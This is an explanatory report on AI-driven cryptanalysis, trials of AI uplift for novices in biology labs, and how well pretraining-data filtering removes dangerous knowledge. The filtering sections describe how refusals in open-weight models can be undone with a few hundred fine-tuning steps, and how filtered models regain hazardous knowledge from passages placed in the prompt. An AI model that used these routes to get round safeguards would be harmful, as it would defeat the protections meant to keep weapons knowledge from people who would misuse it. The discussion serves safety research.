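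The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that the attack on HAWK needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a much more thorough use of well-known tools. The weakness therefore followed from public mathematics, though nobody had stated it. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team attacked HAWK by a different mathematical route with GPT-5.6, which suggests that the weakness was not especially well hidden, even though expert reviewers had missed it.

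More such weaknesses probably remain. Green explains that public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely, depends on a handful of problems that people believe are hard, and that too few people have studied them to be sure they are.

The recent RSA records involved much less discovery. RSA is secure only if nobody can find the two prime numbers whose product is a given very large number. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit challenge number, and on September 19 Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored one of 896 bits. Both used AI coding agents, which adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* stresses that the first record used a known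 algorithm. That calculation would have taken a single graphics chip about 4,900 days and cost the equivalent of $414,000, and Lu estimates that its longest stage had become about ten times cheaper.

The method had been in print for decades, so the agents contributed engineering. Their engineering still matters for security. Weis says many organisations with large numbers of graphics chips could now break 1024-bit keys, although the 2048-bit keys in common use are far stronger.

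### Findings that the companies keep secret

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had independently discovered flaws in cryptography now in use on the internet, unlike HAWK, which never protected anyone's data. The flaws lie in the mathematics, not in faulty software, and so "have always existed". The companies say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the newer post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses. They reported the findings to the US government, restricted access to them, and are not publishing their methods.

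Like the Riemann hypothesis, these weaknesses followed from accepted mathematics all along. Outsiders cannot tell whether the models combined published techniques, as with HAWK, or needed something new. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) writes that, as he understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy, so everyone else has only partial information. Rumours started before the government's first announcement on December 2. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026) reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining a claim that an AI laboratory had broken RSA-2048. No laboratory has said it has done so.

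The secret findings are also easy to confuse with results on post-quantum cryptography that Anthropic published on November 30. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), independent cryptographers judged that the attack in those results currently needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are themselves far from practical.

An episode from earlier in 2026 suggests that withholding a method may not work for long. In March, Google researchers found a way to reduce the resources a future quantum computer would need to break the signatures that Bitcoin uses, but they withheld the design. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush et al., 2026) instead gives a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that the design exists without revealing it. By June, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for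 Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) had presented a design that performed about as well, using around 1.5% more qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and 6.5% to 10% fewer of one resource-intensive type of operation.

The open literature must have implied most of the improvement, since an outsider could reach it in about two months. The announcement may have helped, because a researcher who thinks there is a one in 100 chance that an improvement exists has little reason to spend months looking for it until somebody proves that it does. EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google’s Hidden Shor Optimization*, which relies on posts by the Ethereum researcher Justin Drake, adds that the program Google used to verify its secret design now scores entries in a public contest to beat that design, and that amateurs are competing with the help of AI.

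Anthropic and OpenAI face the same difficulty on a larger scale. They had to say something, because organisations will not replace their cryptography without a reason, but now every rival knows there is something to find. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is plausible if the findings follow from published mathematics, but less so if they depended on models that nobody else has. Replacing the cryptography will also come too late for some data. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the US National Security Agency warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can decrypt them.

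### What novices managed in a laboratory

Most research on AI and biological weapons concerns a different kind of help. It tests whether a model lets inexperienced people do what experts can already do, an improvement researchers call uplift. Early studies tested planning on paper, with mixed results. Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of the RAND Corporation found in 2024 that teams with a language model produced plans no more viable than those of teams with only the internet. In 2025 Anthropic reported that people using Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high on a planning exercise as people without it, though the groups were small.

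Making an experiment work takes much more than a plan, so Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

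Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core set of tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. These results show no sign of uplift, but with so few successes the trial could easily have missed some. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures were more favourable to the models. Participants with a model were ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps, and 69% of them succeeded at one of the tasks, compared with 55% of those without one. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They ran this analysis after the trial, when they knew how few people had finished. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely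 for those models and those users.

Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, which fits the idea that people learn laboratory skills better by watching. People who used the models more did not succeed more often.

The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project, so real work would be harder. But the models tested are now well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst case for the most capable systems.

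### Information or practice

Some people think that information is the main barrier between a malicious person and a biological weapon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that certain steps in making one require expertise that search engines and textbooks don't provide, and that this helps keep people safe. If a model can supply that expertise, many more people could attempt an attack. Equipment is also getting cheaper, and a model that answers questions at any hour and examines photographs of a failed experiment might teach some practical skill.

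Others think skill, materials and organisation matter far more than anything a person can read. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons depend so heavily on tacit knowledge that the world could partly "uninvent" them if designers stopped work and trained no successors for a generation. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a similar case in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). State programmes with money, trained staff and written instructions struggled to reproduce their own results at new sites. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo also had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the 1990s failed.

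Hong and colleagues' results don't fit either view well. Experts had expected one task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but novices with only the internet found it fairly easy. The models helped least on a task with a lot of design work, where they often gave wrong answers. Better models could correct that information, but they wouldn't fix a lack of manual skill.

The disagreement is partly about whether to count relative or absolute risk. Roughly,

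P(success) = P(information) × P(materials) × P(practice),

where each factor is the chance of getting past that barrier, given that the person has got past the earlier ones. Suppose a model raises the first factor from 20% to 80%, while the other two multiply to one in 10,000. The chance of success quadruples, from one in 50,000 to one in 12,500. The first group can fairly say that the model has made an attack four times as likely, and the second can fairly say that nearly every attempt will still fail.

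The calculation probably overstates the increase. People who could not gather the information without help are likely to be worse than average at laboratory work, so many of those who get past the first barrier with a model's help would fail at a later one. But the total risk also depends on how many people try, and easier access to information might encourage more people to do so.

### Known weapons and new ones

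AI companies already treat known and new weapons differently. Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with non-novel chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. According to *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), the company treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that the tests behind such judgments would catch a sudden jump in ability. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework similarly distinguishes helping novices create known threats from helping experts develop new ones.

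For a known weapon, a model mostly has to find or explain what somebody has already worked out. A novel weapon would require knowledge that texts imply but don't state, or that no text contains. This distinction is imperfect because a weapon can be "non-novel" even when its design isn't public. The bomb that the Livermore physicists designed was a known weapon, but they still had to infer its design.

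It is also much easier to test whether a model helps with known weapons than with new ones. Experts know the right answers for known weapons, so they can mark the model's responses or watch whether novices do better with it. Nobody has the right answers for a weapon that does not exist, and nobody could responsibly build the weapon to see whether a proposal works. Evaluators have to test something harmless instead, such as how well the model does ordinary biological research, and then guess how far that ability carries over. This difficulty alone makes Mowshowitz's doubt reasonable.

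### Who can afford to check

The HAWK attack is easy to verify because anyone can run the code on a key from the challenge version and see within hours whether it succeeds. The same model also found an attack that is harder to verify, a faster one on a weakened version of AES, a cipher that protects a large share of the world's data. That attack is still far from practical to run, so people had to check the reasoning instead. The model took about a week to develop it, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Green notes that a proof in Lean can help, but an expert still has to confirm that the formal theorem matches the intended claim.

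Checking an idea in biology usually takes laboratory work. If an experiment fails, the person running it cannot be sure that the idea was wrong, because they may simply have done the experiment badly.

AI will therefore probably uncover implied weaknesses in cryptography well before it uncovers implied dangers in biology. Software can propose and test thousands of attacks on a cipher overnight. A group looking for a new biological weapon would face the same selection problem as a drug company, and would have to work in secret with fewer people and less money. Governments can also regulate laboratories, equipment and suppliers, but they have no practical way to stop people from doing calculations. The protection in biology would weaken if simulations became accurate enough to replace experiments, or if automated laboratories offered cheap testing to any paying customer.

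Defenders also benefit when schemes are easy to check, because they can find a weak one and replace it, as they did with HAWK. But replacement takes time, and Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems to new cryptography. Biological weaknesses are harder to fix because people can't replace their immune systems.

There seems to be no public estimate of how much dangerous knowledge existing text implies without stating it. For weapons, testing a model trained on old text against later discoveries would require a list of dangerous discoveries, which nobody should publish. A laboratory that ran the test would also have good reason to keep the result private.

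Researchers could run a safer version in cryptography, because people stop using schemes once they are broken. For example, they could test whether a capable model whose training data end before 2022 finds the attack on SIKE. A few dozen tests like this would give a rough success rate for cryptography, though it would not carry over to biology, where much depends on experiments and practical skill. An estimate for biology would be especially useful to developers who filter training data, since they can remove a document that states something dangerous but may have to leave in the harmless ones that imply it.

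## Whether removing documents removes the knowledge

Developers filter training data in the hope that a model can't explain what it has never read. This should work for a fact that appears in only a few documents. The result is less clear when the remaining documents imply the fact, or when a capable model could work it out from general knowledge.

A typical filter gives every document a score for how likely it is to contain something dangerous. Developers drop the documents that score above a threshold and train the model on the rest. A corpus is too large for people to read, so a smaller model called a classifier usually assigns the scores. Lowering the threshold removes more dangerous documents, but also more harmless ones.

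Because dangerous documents are rare, most of what a filter removes may be harmless. Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents and one in 10,000 is dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous documents and wrongly flags 1% of the others would remove 9,500 dangerous documents and about a million harmless ones. It would leave 500 dangerous documents behind.

The main alternative to filtering is to let the model learn everything and then train it to refuse dangerous requests. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also monitor how people use it. Neither safeguard is much use once a company publishes the weights, because anyone can then run the model privately and train it further, and a few hundred training steps are usually enough to undo the refusals. Filtering is attractive for open-weight models because the model should have no dangerous knowledge to recover.

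### City 50337

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can infer a missing fact from hints. They further trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, on statements about the distance and direction between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". One statement gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres, but none identified it as Paris.

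Each distance puts the city somewhere on a circle, and three circles are normally enough to fix a point, so a person with a globe could solve the puzzle. The model's task was harder because it was trained on the statements one at a time, had none of them in its prompt during testing, and could not write out any reasoning. The researchers also added errors to the distances and used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away.

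The model named the right city 56% of the time, averaged over five hidden cities. It could also use what it had inferred. When asked about a common food in the hidden city, it gave the right answer a probability of 57%, even though the other options came from neighbouring countries.

In another test, each training document gave only the result of a single coin toss. In 22 of 24 cases, the researchers could tell from a model's probabilities whether its coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Making that distinction with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses, so the models had combined weak evidence from many separate documents.

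The models could describe simple functions such as x + 14 after seeing only inputs and outputs, but struggled with more complex ones. When the data came from a mixture of two unnamed functions, they did better than guessing but still poorly. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences in cases that matter for safety. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both models.

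The researchers got similar results when they repeated one task with Llama 3, an open model. In 2025 Atticus Wang and colleagues studied the effect in open models and found a simple explanation for many cases. The extra training added roughly the same shift to the model's internal activity every time, which pushed the model towards a concept it already had.

That explanation makes the result less worrying for filtering. The model already knew a lot about Paris and only had to connect it with a new name. It also had about 5,000 statements on each hidden city, all with the same label. A real corpus doesn't label the gaps a filter leaves, and the missing fact may not be one of a few familiar options. These differences probably make reconstruction harder, but a more capable model might still manage it.

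### Training a model without the documents

Filtering a whole corpus is a more realistic test, because the hints that remain are whatever people happened to write. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They targeted fairly harmless biology as a stand-in for truly dangerous material, and tested the models' knowledge of it with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions.

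The filter first flagged documents that contained at least two words from a list of technical terms. The strictest version removed all of them, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.4% in a shorter final part. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final part and put back almost half. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training required.

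The filtered models did worse than an unfiltered one on the multiple-choice questions, and no better than chance when they had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives. They showed no overall loss on tests outside biology.

The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material. They withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. One such safeguard quickly stopped working even with further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while training on those articles had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

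This further training used less than 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good training text would be harder to get than computing power, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That cost is a real obstacle for an individual but a small one for a government.

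The results are also some evidence against reconstruction. More than 90% of the corpus remained, including a lot of ordinary biology, and the models still couldn't work out the missing facts. But these were small models that answered without written reasoning, and the strict filter probably removed many hints along with the facts. Models that can derive new theorems might infer much more from the same text.

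### Putting the documents back in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information from a document it never saw in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of a language model, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of the chosen subject made answering harder, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and a relevant passage in the prompt.

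This matters because many models can now search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could find the same information with the same search tool, so the model adds little. That is a good answer when one page states the whole fact, but a weaker one when the information is scattered over hundreds of papers, because a model could save the person the work of reading and combining them. Models are also much better at combining facts in a prompt than facts they have to recall, as the two-hop tests showed. Filtering may therefore be least effective against scattered knowledge when a model has a search tool.

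### How much did the filter remove?

Anthropic tried filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both sets had the same number of documents. At their chosen filtering threshold, accuracy on questions about harmful subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or ordinary science.

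Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, which would score 25%. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know, the unfiltered model knew roughly 12% of the answers and the filtered one roughly 8%, or about two-thirds as many.

Both teams found that careful filtering does little harm to a model's other abilities. O'Brien has described their results as similar, but Anthropic's filter had a much smaller effect on the knowledge it targeted. The reasons are unclear, because the teams removed different material and tested different models, and multiple-choice scores this low are hard to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original biology questions, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

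A developer who has tested only the classifier can't be sure what the finished model will know. In Anthropic's comparison of classifiers, the most accurate one on artificial test documents was a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. The researchers instead had a smaller classifier scan everything and, in one version, had Sonnet review what it flagged. This two-step filter slightly increased the model's score on harmful questions. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because real documents differ from the artificial ones.

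### Hacking ability without the hacking material

Filtering had a modest effect on a much more capable model in October 2026. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had found that its models got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as it trained them more, although it had not set out to teach this. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the improvement to security material in the general data it used midway through training and to security tasks in its RL. Moonshot removed both before releasing the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept ordinary programming tasks.

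On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model, trained without it, solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The new training added about 57 percentage points with the security material and 48 without it, so roughly five-sixths of the improvement remained after the material was removed.

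The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. An attack that needed five independent successes, each as likely as success on one of these tasks, would work about 61% of the time without the cuts and 35% with them. For a single task, though, the success rate falls only from 90.5% to 81%.

Much of a model's ability to find security flaws probably comes from general programming skill. Finding a security flaw requires understanding what a program does and noticing where that differs from what its author intended, which is also how programmers find ordinary bugs. An AI developer can't remove that skill without making the model worse at programming.

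However, the comparison doesn't show how a model would do if it had never read anything about hacking. K3.1 Pro is a version of K3 with more training after pretraining, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and Maier describes cuts only to the later stages. K3.1 Pro therefore presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. The filter may also have missed some relevant material. A model trained from scratch without any such material might score well below 81%.

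Moonshot aimed only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot reported that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test, so the cuts took Kimi from above that model to below it. This may be a reasonable policy for a company that doesn't want to make matters worse, but it leaves a very capable model publicly available.

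### Telephone numbers and multiplication

Filtering should work well for biological facts and badly for hacking if its success depends on whether the remaining text implies what was removed. If a developer removes every page with a particular person's telephone number, a model can't work out the number, because nothing in the remaining text determines it. If the developer removes every page stating that 43 × 37 = 1591, a model that can multiply will still get the answer. Better models can derive facts of this second kind more easily, so filtering them out gives less protection as models improve.

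These two cases correspond to Kalai and Vempala's arbitrary and systematic facts. Cryptography has some extreme examples of systematic facts. Nobody had written a description of the attack on HAWK, so a filter could not have kept the attack from Claude Mythos Preview by removing one. The developer would have had to remove the underlying mathematics, which would also have made the model much less useful to people who design secure systems.

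Even an arbitrary fact can survive filtering if enough documents repeat it. If a filter misses 5% of dangerous documents at random, a fact in one document has a 5% chance of getting through, while a fact in 50 documents has a 92% chance. The 92% figure may overstate the problem, because a model may need more than one surviving copy to learn the fact. Still, obscure details are easier to remove than common knowledge.

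O'Brien and colleagues reach a similar view from their own results and earlier work. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small number of documents but is unsuited to general tendencies, such as writing abuse. Other researchers had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into producing it, perhaps because a model needs some understanding of abuse to avoid it.

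Many details of living things are accidents of evolution, and scientists usually have to measure them. That makes filtering more promising in biology than in cybersecurity. Biological work also requires practical skill that was never in the documents. But programs can come to predict facts that scientists once had to measure. For example, finding a protein's structure used to take long laboratory work, and AlphaFold can now often predict it from the protein's sequence. Removing a measured structure from the training data does little good once a model can predict it.

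Nobody seems to have tested directly how this changes with model size. Researchers could remove a harmless subject from a corpus, leave the neighbouring subjects in, and train models of increasing size on the rest. They could then check whether the larger models rebuild the missing knowledge when each is allowed to write out its reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues list the effect of scale as future work, and training large models from scratch is expensive enough to explain why nobody has done it.

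### Grading biological data

Some models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of prose. Their developers can leave out whole groups of organisms, which is easier than judging millions of web pages. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model it released in 2025. The model predicted those viruses' sequences poorly. Other researchers later found that further training on some of the excluded data could restore part of this ability.

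In early 2026 Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University and other biosecurity researchers proposed a more general system, which would grade biological data by how much they could help a model acquire dangerous abilities. Its five levels resemble the biosafety levels that laboratories already use. Most data would stay open, and only the small share of greatest concern would have stricter access rules.

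Grading has an advantage over filtering because it can control who gets the data, whereas a filter protects only the models of developers who choose to use it. But grading can't recall data that people have already copied. Grading datasets one at a time can also miss implied knowledge, because two datasets that each deserve a low grade might together support a dangerous conclusion. American classification rules address this problem by covering compilations. Grades would also need regular review, since a dataset that was of little use to the models of 2024 might be very useful to later ones.

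Both approaches hinder legitimate research, because people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests need much of the same knowledge. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mostly weakened the model in ordinary chemistry and biology. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard tests don't detect.

A company that runs the model on its own servers could reduce this drawback, because the model can use information supplied in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive knowledge out of the weights and storing it in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for trusted users. A vaccine researcher would then get full answers, while an anonymous user would get a model that lacked the relevant facts. Somebody would still have to decide whom to trust, and researchers at small or little-known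 institutions might find it hardest to qualify. The arrangement also wouldn't work for open-weight models, because their users can supply their own documents.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether companies are striking the right balance. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the large developers could certainly filter their data but reveal very little about whether they do. OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of its open-weight model. A company that doesn't want to describe its filter could still publish the model's scores with and without it, as Moonshot did. This would give outsiders some idea of how much the filter achieved.
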